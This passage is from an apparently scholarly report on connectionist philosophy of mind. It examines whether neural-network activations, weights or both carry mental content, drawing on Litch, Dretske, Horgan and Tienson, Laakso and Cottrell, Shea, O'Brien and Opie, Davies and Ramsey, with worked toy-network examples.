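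Her variation on the bacteria example causes more problems. If the magnet means food because food made it useful, then R seems to mean a source of warmth rather than a fire, since only the air temperature trained the robot. The robot never encountered a fire that gave no heat, or a heater that looked nothing like a fire. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), another dissertation, argues more generally that Dretske's theory fails to derive the kind of intentionality that beliefs have from natural relations like these. Whatever R means, we still have to ask whether it is an activation state, a weight state or both.

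### Baker's charge of circularity

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who chaired Litch's dissertation committee, had argued in 1991 that Dretske's account is circular. Litch sums up the charge as three claims to which Dretske seems committed:

1. The explanatory role of a state is its causal role.
2. A state has an explanatory role because it has a meaning.
3. A state has a meaning because it has a causal role.

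Together, they seem to imply that a state has its causal role because it has its causal role.

Dretske replied that the causal role that gives a state its meaning differs from the one that its meaning explains. A state acquires its meaning when it comes to cause some movement during learning. That meaning then helps to explain what the state causes later, which is typically a different movement. If the robot took a detour around a burning hut, R's meaning would help to explain the detour, but R would already have acquired that meaning during learning.

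Litch defends the account similarly, arguing that R means fire now because it links the presence of a fire to the robot's response. R acquired this role because it occurred when fires were present during training, so the thermometer's signals shaped its effects. If R had occurred with human faces instead, the robot would have received different signals, and R would have different effects today.

This removes the circle, but it gives meaning a smaller causal role. According to Litch, R indicated fire before training but did not yet mean it. So R's indicating fire shaped the weights, and R came to mean fire as a result. Malcolm's doubt about the man on the ladder therefore applies to the robot's detour too.

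### The elimination in four steps

So far, R is just whatever in the network registers the fire. To find out what it is, Litch asks whether single units or patterns over many units carry content, and whether the content belongs to activations, to weights or to both. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Single units obey the clearest rules in a network, because each unit's activation follows from its inputs by a fixed function. But after training, a unit's activation seldom goes with any one thing that people have a word for. At best, the unit stands for a long list of alternatives. Patterns over many units are therefore better candidates.
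2. A mental causal law says that one mental state causes another, or causes some behaviour. Patterns of weights do not cause one another, and one is not immediately followed by the next. So patterns of weights alone cannot be mental states.
3. Patterns of activation do follow one another, and they also lead to behaviour. But they do so in a law-like way only relative to the weights. So patterns of activation alone cannot be mental states either.
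4. That leaves patterns of activation and weights together.

Litch describes the result as a line of succession. Given a series of inputs, the weights determine which patterns of activation follow which, and the current pattern marks the network's place in the line.

Litch admits that the first step is inconclusive. A defender of single units could say that mental laws concern contents that ordinary language expresses badly. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice in explaining the meaning of words by the contents of thoughts would object that a language developed to express thoughts should have words for those contents. But others follow Wittgenstein in explaining the meaning of words by social practice, so they have no reason to expect words to match the contents of thoughts. People don't mention such contents when they report their own thoughts either, but those reports may be unreliable.

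Litch even argues, against Smolensky, that laws can be about the content of single units. Smolensky had placed the exact laws at the level of units. As Litch reads him, he thought those laws could not be about content because rules about numbers already cover everything the units do. She answers that if the units had acquired different contents in training, they would also have acquired different weights and would now behave differently.

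Litch mentions trained networks that did their tasks well although nobody had found a consistent match between their patterns and ordinary concepts. The best known was Gorman and Sejnowski's network for identifying mines by sonar. Litch was "not quite sure what to make of such networks". If a mismatch with ordinary concepts counts against single units, it should also count against the patterns in these networks.

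### Which units make up a pattern

If content belongs to patterns, we also need to know how much of the network a pattern covers. If the only bearers were states of the whole network, a belief and a desire could not be two separate states that together cause an action. Litch therefore allows for smaller patterns, provided that they are causally isolatable. On her definition, a pattern over some of a network's units is causally isolatable if

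- a mental causal law mentions its content, and
- the other contentful states in that law interact with it in such a way that the units outside the pattern are irrelevant to the law's operation.

Litch considers it an empirical question whether real networks contain such patterns. If they do not, only states of the whole network remain as candidates for mental states.

The definition is about units, so it leaves open which weights belong to which pattern. Suppose one pattern over three hidden units means fire and another pattern over the same units means water. If each bearer includes the weights of the connections to and from those units, then both include the same weights and differ only in their activations. As long as a network's weights stay fixed, all the joint states it passes through share the same weight state.

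Litch gives several reasons for thinking that human minds use patterns over many units. One is that people generalise easily. Suppose a network has learned the right responses to four inputs and is then given a fifth, which resembles two of them in some respects and the other two in others. If similar inputs produce similar patterns, the network will tend to produce a suitable blend of the learned responses. If each thing had its own unit, the designer would have to add a separate procedure for comparing things.

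Another reason is that people can lose a representation bit by bit. Stich had described a woman who gradually lost the ability to think about President McKinley. A pattern can lose its parts one at a time, but Litch thinks a representation in a single unit would be either all there or all gone. People can also retrieve a memory from one part of it, as when someone runs through common women's names to recall an acquaintance's name. And they can form new representations on the spot. Litch thinks both are easier with patterns, though she treats these reasons as less important.

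Litch argues that a pattern can have effects without anything looking over the whole network and noticing it, because mental laws are no different from other causal laws in this respect. If mental laws needed an observer to notice when their conditions were met, so would all other causal laws, which is clearly false.

These are reasons to prefer patterns to single units, as she intended, but they don't help us choose between activations and weights. They would all still hold if patterns of activation alone carried content.

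### Weights as background conditions

In the third step, activation patterns fail because their effects depend on the weights. But Litch allows mental laws to depend on conditions that they do not mention. When she discusses classical minds, she notes that the physical states that realise a belief and a desire are not strictly enough to produce an action, because the motor system must be working too. She says that the boundaries of the belief and the desire "leak", but she does not make the motor system part of either. By the same standard, a law about activations could be that a robot with the pattern for a nearby fire backs away, all else equal. Suitable weights would be among the conditions that "all else equal" covers.

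She also treats computers differently from networks, and she needs a reason for doing so. A Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. Litch defines its total state as its internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of the head that reads the tape. The table is not part of this state, even though a different table would lead from the same state to a different next state. Yet she says the representational states of a network "include" its program, by which she means its weights.

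The best reply is that weights differ from both a working motor system and a table of rules. An "all else equal" clause normally covers conditions whose absence would be a breakdown, such as a working motor system. A robot that has learned to ignore fires has different weights, but it has not broken down. Litch holds that a classical mind's table of rules, its program, consists of the mental laws themselves, which learning never changes. Weights change with learning and differ between individuals. If they were only background conditions, each network would have its own laws, and there would be no general psychology of networks. Treating weights as part of the state allows a single law to cover every network of the same design.

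But that single law is the transition rule, which connects numbers without reference to contents, so the law that the reply makes general is no longer a mental law.

Litch has another reply, based on her view that all the relevant beliefs and desires belong in the law itself, not in the "all else equal" clause. If the robot's weights hold the belief that fires are hot, a law about how it responds to fires should mention those weights. This is reasonable, but it assumes that weights can hold beliefs, which the elimination was supposed to help decide.

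### A stronger connection that changes nothing

The two-unit network from the start of the report shows another problem. Its only connection runs from unit 1 to unit 2, and a unit switches on if its summed input exceeds 0.5. The table gives the next activation state for three different weights on this connection:

| Current activation state | Next state with weight 0.4 | Next state with weight 1 | Next state with weight 2 |
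|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.4 changes what the network does, but raising it from 1 to 2 does not. Yet if a joint state includes the exact value of the weight, every joint state with weight 2 differs from every joint state with weight 1. If beliefs were such joint states, raising the weight would replace all of the network's beliefs with others that had the same effects on its activations.

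In a larger network, one round of training can change most of the weights slightly, so learning one trivial fact would replace every belief. Two networks with different training would almost never share a belief either, much as Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued from Networks A and B. Litch cannot accept this result, because she assumes that many different believers fall under the same mental laws. Her requirement that laws be simple also counts against the result, since there would be one law for weight 1 and another for weight 2 where a single law would do.

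She has a good answer available from her account of computers, in which a computational state corresponds to a large class of physical states. For example, the head of a Turing machine could be in many slightly different positions while reading the third square of the tape, and all of them count as the same state. Types of joint state could also be classes, such as "unit 1 is on, and the weight is above 0.5", which covers both a weight of 1 and a weight of 2. This type would combine an activation state with one of Smolensky's regions of weight space.

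The right classes are hard to pick out. Suppose we define a class as a pattern of activation together with any weights that make it lead to a certain second pattern. States in the class then lead to the second pattern by definition, but Litch requires a causal law to hold as a matter of nature, not logic. The description "above 0.5" avoids this problem because we need the transition rule to work out what a weight in that range will do. For a network with many thousands of weights, we would need a similar description that did not simply list the weights by their effects, and Litch's argument doesn't provide one.

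### Training and the comparison with computers

During training, each round replaces the old weights with new ones according to a definite rule, which conflicts with the claim in the second step that one pattern of weights does not follow another. Litch herself says that learning involves mental causal laws, and the final chapter of her dissertation depends on weights changing.

That chapter asks whether connectionism and the classical view are "qualitatively distinct". Litch finds that they are not committed to the existence of different things, since both postulate physically realised states that have effects because of their content, and the contents are roughly those of ordinary words and sentences. But she finds that the causal sequences one theory allows cannot be matched one to one with those the other allows. A change in a network's activations moves it to the next place in its line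 of succession, while a change in its weights alters the whole line. Litch holds that learning in a classical mind can change only the stored data, because a system that alters its own program is no longer computing. She concludes that the theories are distinct, since nothing in a classical mind corresponds to a change of weights.

Litch considers two ways of avoiding this conclusion. The first is for a classical theorist to let the mind rewrite its program, but she thinks the mind's states would then lose their content, because they have content only as computational states. The second is to compare the two theories without considering learning. But on Dretske's theory, a network that never learned would have no contentful states, so it could not be a model of a mind.

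Her comparison therefore depends on transitions between weight states, which she overlooks in the second step of her elimination. The best way to repair that step is to use the same kind of argument as in the third, which also gives a better argument for the joint state than Litch's own. Two networks with the same weights can end up with different ones if they receive different inputs or training signals. So changes of weights are law-like only relative to activations, just as changes of activation are law-like only relative to weights. In a simple network that is still learning, we need both the weights and the activations to work out what comes next from the input and the training signal.

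The argument works only while the network is learning. Once the weights are fixed, only the activations and the input vary from step to step. It would be strange if R included the weights during learning but not after an engineer switched off the learning rule.

The fire robot raises a further problem for including all the exact weights in R. Training can make R cause suitable movements only if R already occurs before training is complete. Litch says that R occurred whenever the robot observed a fire, even before it learned. But training changed the weights, so if R included all their exact values, it could not occur both before and after training.

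Perhaps R includes only some of the weights. In a layered network, the connections into the hidden units determine which pattern a fire produces, and the connections out of them determine how that pattern makes the robot move. R might include the first set but not the second, which training must change to give R the right effects. But the usual training methods change both sets, so even the hidden pattern that a fire produces may shift. Litch could again define R as a broad class of joint states, but the robot story is easiest to understand if R is a pattern of activation that recurs, at least roughly, while the weights change.

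A classical system may also have something that corresponds to a change of weights. Engineers usually train networks by simulating them on ordinary computers. The computer's program stays the same, and the weights are numbers in its memory. When the program changes those numbers, the whole later course of the simulated activations changes too. Litch rightly points out that a spring does not compute its movements just because a computer can simulate them, but her test depends only on whether the two sequences of states match.

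Litch could instead say that the states have to match as states with content. The simulation's program has rules for multiplying and adding numbers, whereas a classical mind's program has rules for what its symbols represent. A similar distinction came up in a later exchange. Philosophie.ch's *Mary Litch* lists two articles she published after her dissertation, "Computation, Connectionism and Modelling the Mind" (1997) and a 1999 article on a book by Terence Horgan and John Tienson.

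Horgan (1997), in *Modelling the noncomputational mind*, replies to the first of these. He explains how the transitions between a system's cognitive states could be too complex for any practical program to compute (in his terms, not "tractably computable"), even if a practical program could compute the transitions between the underlying mathematical states. He distinguishes two ways thinking might conform to programmable rules for representations, each corresponding to a constraint on theories of the mind. He accepts Litch's point that the classical view is not committed to the first constraint, but argues that it is committed to the second. If Horgan is right, a fixed program for updating activations and weights does not guarantee programmable rules for the thoughts they realise. That would help Litch distinguish the two theories, but it would not show that weights are part of what carries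 content.

### Triggers and structures

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause because it explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than, say, opening the door. Litch quotes a passage in which Dretske treats a state's meaning as a structuring cause of behaviour, but she doesn't use the distinction in her elimination.

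Applied to the robot, it suggests different roles for activations and weights. A nearby fire produces a pattern of activation, which triggers the retreat. The robot's training is the structuring cause, and the weights are the wiring that training produced. On Dretske's account, R causes the retreat because of what R indicated during training. If R included the weights that connect it to the retreat, R would already contain the connection that its meaning is supposed to explain. It makes more sense to say that R is the pattern of activation, and that its meaning explains why the weights connect it to the retreat.

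Litch could reply that a causal law must state what is enough to produce an effect, and that a trigger is never enough on its own. Pressing a button won't ring a bell unless the two are wired together. What counts as the trigger also depends on what else is happening. If the button is stuck down when an electrician joins the wires, joining the wires triggers the ring. Similarly, if an experimenter held the robot's activations steady and changed a weight, the change of weight could trigger the retreat, with the activations as part of the background.

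This shows that weights can be causes in the same sense as activations, but not that an activation state and a weight state together have a single content. The press and the wiring are together enough to ring the bell, but only the press means somebody is at the door. Litch could add that the robot may still believe fires are hot when no fire is nearby and R is inactive, so something in the weights must hold the belief. But that belief is about fires in general, whereas R registers a particular fire present now. If both are mental states, they have different contents and last for different lengths of time, which is a reason to give them separate bearers.

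## Looking for laws among patterns of activation, 1996 to 2007

Litch argued that content in a network belongs to patterns over many units, but she did not look for laws connecting one pattern with another. A mental law requires a way of sorting activation states by what they are about, so that states of one kind regularly lead to states of another. Anyone who has the weights knows the transition rule for every unit, but still has to find such a sorting.

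### The grouping problem

A network of two units is enough to show the difficulty. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). At every step unit 2 takes the value that unit 1 just had, and unit 1 takes the opposite of the value that unit 2 just had. (Weights of 1 and −1, a bias of 1 on unit 1 and a threshold of 0.5 produce this behaviour.) The network runs through four activation states and then starts again:

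(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0)

If we sort these states by whether unit 1 is on, we can't predict from its being on whether it will be on next, because (1, 0) leads to a state in which it is on and (1, 1) leads to one in which it is off. If we instead sort the states by whether the two units have the same value, a state in which the values are the same always leads to one in which they differ, and vice versa.

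To put this exactly, let F(a) be the activation state that follows a, and let g(a) be the group that a belongs to. A grouping is regular if, for any two states a and b,

if g(a) = g(b), then g(F(a)) = g(F(b))

In a network that receives input, this has to hold for each input. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but only three of those groupings are regular here. One puts all four states in a single group, so its only law is the trivial one that some state follows another. Another puts each state in its own group, so its laws merely repeat the transition rule. That leaves "same or different" as the only useful grouping. Three such units have eight activation states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ activation states, so nobody could try every grouping to find the useful ones.

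Regular transitions between groups of states are not enough for a mental law, because the groups may not be about anything. Their content has to come from somewhere else, such as the learning history in Dretske's theory, and states with the same content may not behave alike. We could guarantee that they do by using their transitions to define which states share a content, but then the law would be true by definition, as with the classes of joint states that Litch needed. She needs a grouping that we can justify by content and that is in fact regular, or nearly so. For a general psychology, the grouping must also extend to other networks, which may have different weights and numbers of units.

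### What the sonar network had learned

The sonar network that puzzled Litch is a doubtful example of a network that resists interpretation. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network*, Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained networks to tell the echo of a metal cylinder from the echo of a rock of similar shape. The input for each echo was 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands. After training on 104 echoes, the best networks classified about 90% of another 104 correctly.

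Gorman and Sejnowski then identified particular features of the signal that the hidden units responded to, and traced these features to the pattern of weights between the input units and the hidden units. They also found that the network's performance and strategy were comparable to those of trained human listeners.

So the hidden units did have an interpretation, though in terms of sonar signals rather than familiar objects. Litch could reply that she was asking only about concepts easy to express. But if people do the same task in a similar way and cannot easily say which features they rely on, the lack of an ordinary word is a poor reason to deny that a state has content.

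The sonar network has a different shortcoming for finding mental laws. Like Network A, it starts afresh with each input, and its hidden states can lead only to the output "cylinder" or "rock".

### Soft laws on a landscape

The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson expected to find psychological laws in networks, but not the kind Litch wanted. In *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), they describe a network's possible activation states as points on a landscape. The weights shape the landscape, and the network's activity moves over it much as a ball rolls downhill. Some of the points realise mental states. Learning reshapes the landscape and so changes the routes from one mental state to the next.

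For some networks the landscape is more than a metaphor. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how to calculate the height of each point when every connection has the same weight in both directions and the units change one at a time. For two units with values a₁ and a₂, each either 1 or −1, and a connection of weight w between them, the height is

−w a₁a₂

The low points are the two states in which the units agree if w is 1, and the two in which they differ if w is −1. The state (1, 1) is therefore a low point on the first landscape and a peak on the second. The four-state network above has no landscape of this kind, because it moves through its states in a cycle, and height can't keep falling around a cycle. For networks in general, "landscape" is only a metaphor for the transition rule with the weights held fixed.

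Horgan and Tienson thought that many beliefs and desires could influence the network's course at once, without any rule for combining them. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, sums up their view as a denial that exceptionless rules about representations govern thought. On their view, thought instead shows tendencies that other factors can defeat, and the dynamics of the brain's networks sustain these tendencies. Horgan and Tienson called the laws describing such tendencies "soft".

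A soft law has psychological exceptions, and no list of psychological conditions covers them all. The thirsty woman in Litch's example might leave her glass of water because she thinks it is contaminated, but also because it belongs to a guest, she has promised to fast until sunset, or she is posing for a portrait. Litch would write all such conditions into the law, but Horgan and Tienson, like Dreyfus, think the list is endless.

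Part of their evidence was that researchers in classical artificial intelligence had failed to find rules for deciding which of a person's many beliefs are relevant to a problem. This failure is some evidence that no such rules exist, but it could have many other causes. The success of later networks does not settle the question either, because a network might follow rules about content that nobody has managed to extract from it.

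If Horgan and Tienson are right, mental states fail Litch's own version of the causal-law criterion, which requires one mental state to be enough, barring breakdowns, to bring about the next, but can still pass the version based on Woodward's interventions. Whether the woman drinks may depend on whether she believes the glass is full, over a wide range of circumstances, even if nobody can list the exceptions.

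However, the landscape does not solve the grouping problem. Some of its points are supposed to realise mental states, but we still have no method for finding out which points realise which states. O'Brien argues that the picture commits connectionists to a resemblance theory of content, on which a state represents something by resembling it in some respect. This is to be expected if the network's course depends on where its points lie in relation to one another, because that course will then make sense in terms of content only if those positions somehow mirror relations among the things represented.

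### Comparing networks by their distances

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare such positions across networks by comparing the distances between activation states instead of the states themselves. They proposed it in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and published a fuller study in 2000. The experimenter gives two trained networks the same samples, records the hidden activation state that each sample produces, and measures the distance between every pair of states within each network.

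Let x₁ to xₙ be the distances in one network, and let y₁ to yₙ be the distances between the same pairs of samples in the other. Their measure, which comes from the statistician Louis Guttman, is

G = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| |yᵢ − yⱼ|

where each sum runs over all pairs of distances. A product on the top line is positive if the two networks agree about which of two distances is larger, and negative if they disagree. G is therefore 1 if the networks put all the distances in the same order, and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Here are invented distances for three colour samples in three networks:

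| Pair of samples | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Orange and blue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Red and blue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The distances are in the same order in X and Y, so G is 1, although every distance differs between the two. The order of the last two distances is reversed in Z, and G for X and Z is 0.11/0.13, or about 0.85. The formula uses only distances, so the networks don't need the same number of hidden units.

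In the 2000 study, the networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The experimenters coded the samples in four ways, using from 1 to 96 input units, and gave the networks between one and ten hidden units. Networks with at least three hidden units all arranged the samples in much the same way. The input codes resembled one another much less closely, so the coding alone did not explain the similarity.

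This result is a stronger reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon than the similarity between NETtalk's cluster trees, because it holds across networks with different sizes and input encodings.

But a high score is not evidence that the states have the same effects. Suppose we copy one of the colour networks and, in the copy, swap the weights leading to the "red" and "green" output units. The hidden activation states don't change, so G is 1, yet the copy now outputs "green" for red samples. G therefore cannot establish that similar states fall under the same laws. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a related warning about representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains and artificial networks. They argue that mistaken conclusions about mechanisms, drawn from such comparisons, could lead to contradictory findings.

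### Whether position can fix content

The philosopher Paul Churchland used the colour networks to defend his theory of content. He had once held that an activation state gets its content from its position along the axes of a space with one axis for each hidden unit. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what made an axis in one network stand for the same thing as an axis in another. In 1998 Churchland said instead that a state's content depends on its position relative to other contentful states and on its causal relations to things in the world.

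Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that networks with different numbers of hidden units still could not share contents, because an extra unit would add a dimension of meaning. For example, the content "wet and drinkable" differs from the content "wet, drinkable and H₂O". They also argued that two contents cannot be similar unless two states can have the same content.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea answers both arguments in his doctoral thesis (Shea 2008). The argument about dimensions assumes that each unit has a content of its own, an assumption Churchland had given up. In answer to the argument about identity, a theory can state the condition for two states to have the same content even if no two networks ever meet it exactly. Both answers seem right insofar as they show that Churchland's position is coherent.

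They leave part of the original worry in place, though. If three hidden states, for red, green and blue, are all equally far apart, exchanging the labels "red" and "green" leaves every distance the same, so we cannot work out from the distances which state is about which colour. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which sample produced each state and use the samples to match the states of two networks. A state is therefore about red because of its causal relation to red things, and the geometry can at most help to show that two networks treat red as similar to the same other colours.

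Francisco Calvo Garzón pointed out in 2003 that two networks might also represent the same colours but arrange them differently. Shea accepts this. He takes a high score as strong evidence of shared content only when the networks have learned the same task, and he does not think networks must have a high score to share content.

### Clusters as bearers of content

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposes a way to decide which states have content. Clark had already looked for beliefs among clusters of hidden activation states, but Shea gives a more exact reason for treating clusters as what carries content. A trained network can often classify samples that were not in its training set. A new sample may produce an exact activation state that has never occurred before, but that state often falls inside a cluster that formed during training. If we treat all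 the states in a cluster as one type, much as an engineer treats a range of voltages in a computer as a 1, the network is doing with the new sample what it learned to do with the old ones.

On the account in Shea's thesis, a cluster represents that the current sample has a certain property. To find the property, we look for one that

- samples in the cluster share,
- distinguishes them from samples in the other clusters, and
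- is relevant, causally or by definition, to the categories that the output units represent.

The property may be one the trainer did not have in mind. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about how members of a family were related, and its hidden units became sensitive to age and nationality, although the training data mentioned neither.

This account answers Stich's question about when a network misrepresents something. If a new letter that stands for a consonant produces a state in NETtalk's cluster for vowels, the network has misrepresented the letter. The account also excludes networks that have learned nothing, because random weights normally produce no meaningful clusters. The view that every hidden unit has its own content implies that even an untrained network would be full of contentful states, since something activates each unit.

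In NETtalk, a state in the vowel cluster leads to the output for some vowel sound, but which sound depends on where in the cluster the state lies. There could be a law that NETtalk outputs a vowel sound whenever it represents a letter as a vowel, but a law about a particular sound would need smaller groups of states. Shea allows for finer levels of description in such cases.

Such a law might be true by definition. Shea identifies clusters using only the samples that the trained network classifies correctly, so the right output is guaranteed for those samples. The law has to be tested on new samples, because the definition doesn't ensure that a new sample in the vowel cluster will produce the output for a vowel. Networks often succeed with new samples, and this is evidence for a regularity about content, not just a convenient reason for talking about content.

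The argument for clusters also depends on nearby states having similar effects on the next layer, which is only roughly true. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and an output unit switches on whenever the first has a value above 0.5, whatever the value of the second. The states (0.49, 0.2) and (0.51, 0.2) are close together but have different effects, while (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) are far apart but have the same effect. Shea suggests drawing the boundaries between clusters partly where small changes make a large difference to the next layer. The states in each cluster would then have more similar effects, but which states share a content would depend partly on the transitions, which brings back the danger that the laws are true by definition.

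Even with good clusters, a network that only classifies things fits far too few laws to have beliefs by Litch's standard. The clusters' content also depends on the trainer, because Shea derives it from the content the trainer chose for the output units.

For networks with loops, Shea extends the proposal to attractors, which are states or cycles of states that the network's activity settles into. On the landscape, an attractor may be the bottom of a valley, and we could group together all the points from which the ball would roll into that valley. This grouping is always regular while the input stays the same, but only because a ball rolling into one valley never crosses into another, so every group leads only to itself. Such a law describes a thought continuing rather than leading to a different one. To find laws of inference, we would have to study how new input moves the network from one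 valley to another, or how activity changes within a single valley.

The weights also have a different role in Shea's account of clusters than in Litch's account. Shea describes clustering as a property of the whole system, including its weights, and the same list of activation values could lie inside a cluster in one network and outside every cluster in another. But when the network represents a letter as a vowel, the state that occurs is an activation state. The weights help determine which type that state belongs to, but they need not be part of the token.

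## Active content and stored content, 1997 to 2007

NETtalk's weights retain what it learned about English spelling even when the network is not processing text. So even if only an activation state can represent a letter as a vowel, as Shea held, perhaps activations and weights both have content, but in different ways. Philosophers who explored this idea borrowed distinctions that Daniel Dennett had drawn in 1982.

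### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Suppose a computer's memory contains the sentences "The bakery is north of the bank" and "The bank is north of the church". By Dennett's definition, a system represents something explicitly if the right part of it contains a structured object with that interpretation, and the system has a way of reading the object. The two sentences are therefore explicit if the program can read them. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, as does the fact that the bakery is north of the church. If the program can also work this fact out and write it down, the fact is potentially explicit. If the program can only print its stored sentences one by one, the fact is still implicit, but the program can't use it.

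Tacit information lies in a system's basic operations. A program might contain a written rule for combining facts about what is north of what, but something has to apply it. If applying it took a second written rule, that rule would need a third, and so on without end. Dennett credits Gilbert Ryle with the conclusion that at some point a system must simply have the know-how.

O'Brien and Opie (1999) apply these definitions to neural networks in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*. They set aside implicit information, because a logical consequence has no effects until something derives it.

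They count a stable pattern of activation as explicit. When the networks they have in mind receive a steady input, their activation values change for a while and then settle. The resulting pattern is a distinct physical object with a structure, and they hold that it has exactly one content. Other parts of the system "read" the pattern, meaning that it affects them in a way that depends on its exact values. The pattern must be stable to do this, because the next network needs a steady input while it settles too. Before a network has settled, they argue, there is no single object to interpret.

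Weights store nothing explicitly, because no part of the table W is an object with a single content. But a trained network can produce the right pattern when it receives the right cue, so the stored information is potentially explicit. It is also tacit, because the same weights determine how the network responds to any input. In a network, potentially explicit and tacit information therefore coincide.

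This gives stored information a causal role that it lacks in a conventional computer. The third fact about the bakery cannot affect what the computer does until the computer derives it, whereas a network's weights affect every response. O'Brien and Opie use this difference to argue that conscious experience consists of stable activation patterns in the brain, and that stored information unconsciously produces these patterns.

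### Problems with the division

The claim that each pattern has a single content is doubtful. In the rose and steak network from 1986, adding the sight of the rose to the sight of the steak gives (0, 0, −2, 2). With the combined weights, this pattern produces the sum of the two smells, (−2, 0, 2, 0). We could equally say that the pattern has one content, a rose together with a steak, or that it has two contents at once. If it has two, activations can hold several items in the same place, much as weights do.

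Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, objected that whether a representation is explicit depends on how the system processes it as well as on its structure. Dennett's definition supports him, since it requires a way of reading the object. If we set every weight leading out of a group of units to zero, the group can still settle into the same pattern, but nothing reads it. So a pattern of activation is explicit only relative to some of the weights. This resembles Litch's reason for combining activations and weights, although a pattern may need the weights without including them, just as a page needs a reader who is not part of the page. In another commentary, Velmans argued that unconscious representations can also be explicit, because they are well formed and have effects. If so, an active belief need not be conscious.

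O'Brien and Opie also deny that a computer simulating a network contains any stable patterns of activation. In their view, it contains symbols that describe such a pattern, and these are no more a pattern of activation than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Nearly all artificial networks, from NETtalk to present-day language models, are programs running on digital hardware, so on a strict reading their activation states are not explicit in O'Brien and Opie's sense. The numbers in the computer's memory do fit Dennett's definition, but they explicitly represent activation values, at least in the first place, rather than roses.

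A further claim is that all the information in a network is active whenever the network responds. This is close to the principle that Forster and Saidel attacked, and the rose and steak network is also evidence against it. All the weights may take part in a response even if some stored items don't affect it.

### One cause behind many transitions

A system can conform to a law without tacitly knowing it, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. In the 1980s Martin Davies developed a test for tacit knowledge that is stricter than mere conformity, building on a proposal by Gareth Evans. When a piece of knowledge would explain a range of transitions from inputs to outputs, a system has that knowledge tacitly only if a single causal factor underlies all of those transitions.

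In an example of Dennett's, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was a good guide to the program's moves, though nothing in the program stated this maxim. By Davies's test, the program holds the maxim tacitly only if its early queen moves have a common cause. If each move comes from a different combination of features, the maxim only summarizes how the program plays. We can look for a common cause by damaging or revising parts of the program, since changing that cause should affect all the early queen moves together.

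A hypothetical network that adds "-ed" to verbs can illustrate how the test applies to distributed weights. It has four input units and one output unit, which adds the ending if its summed input is above 0.5. Each verb activates two input units, and all four weights are 0.4.

| Verb | Active input units | Sum | Sum if weight 1 is zero | Sum if weight 2 is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
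| talk | 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| jump | 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| hop | 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The network fails the test, even though it gets all four verbs right, as a system that knew the rule would. "Walk" and "jump" depend on entirely different weights, and setting any one weight to zero removes the ending from two verbs but not the other two. The verbs share the output unit, but they would share it even if each had its own separate connection. Now suppose we add a hidden unit that every regular verb switches on, and connect only this unit to the output. Cutting that connection removes the ending from every verb, so this second network passes.

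The first network fails the test, as does a look-up table that stores each verb separately. This seems harsh, because if the network had reached these weights by learning only "walk", "talk" and "jump", it would have added the ending to "hop" as well, and the look-up table would not. We could count all four weights as a single factor, but then the whole weight table of any network would be the single factor behind everything it did, and every network would pass the test for every piece of knowledge.

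A trained network with several hidden units might fall between these two cases. If regular verbs all produced hidden patterns in one cluster, and the next layer responded the same way to every pattern in it, the connections that respond to the cluster would together come close to being a common cause, though no single connection would be one.

Passing the test is also not enough for belief. Evans compared a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state leads it only to avoid the food, whereas the man might also warn a child or offer the food to an enemy. The network with the hidden unit is like the rat, because its knowledge of the rule leads only to adding "-ed".

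### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey, the first author of the 1990 argument, came to doubt that weights or hidden units represent anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he recalls that as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s he kept asking how these parts of a network were supposed to function as representations. People often shrugged and asked what else they could be doing. His 1997 article argued that the standard reasons for calling weights and hidden units representations are inadequate, and that explanations of what networks do would lose nothing if we stopped calling them that.

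His book turns the question from San Diego into what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a physical state is a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system. A theory of content does not meet the challenge by itself, because it assumes that the state is a representation and explains only what it is about.

Ramsey thinks that some states in classical theories do meet it, because they are parts of a model. For example, a program might work out how two people are related by tracing lines through a family tree. Tracing the lines gives the right answer because the marks in the tree stand for people.

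Ramsey finds no such role for weights. *Tacit representation and its problems*, a chapter of the book, examines the idea that a system tacitly represents the knowledge that goes with its dispositions. Ramsey replies that a network's architecture causes suitable outputs without any part of it standing for a particular thing, so people who call it a representation are confusing representations with dispositions. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues had argued that dispositions could not be beliefs because they were not discrete causes, but his later objection would apply even to discrete dispositions.

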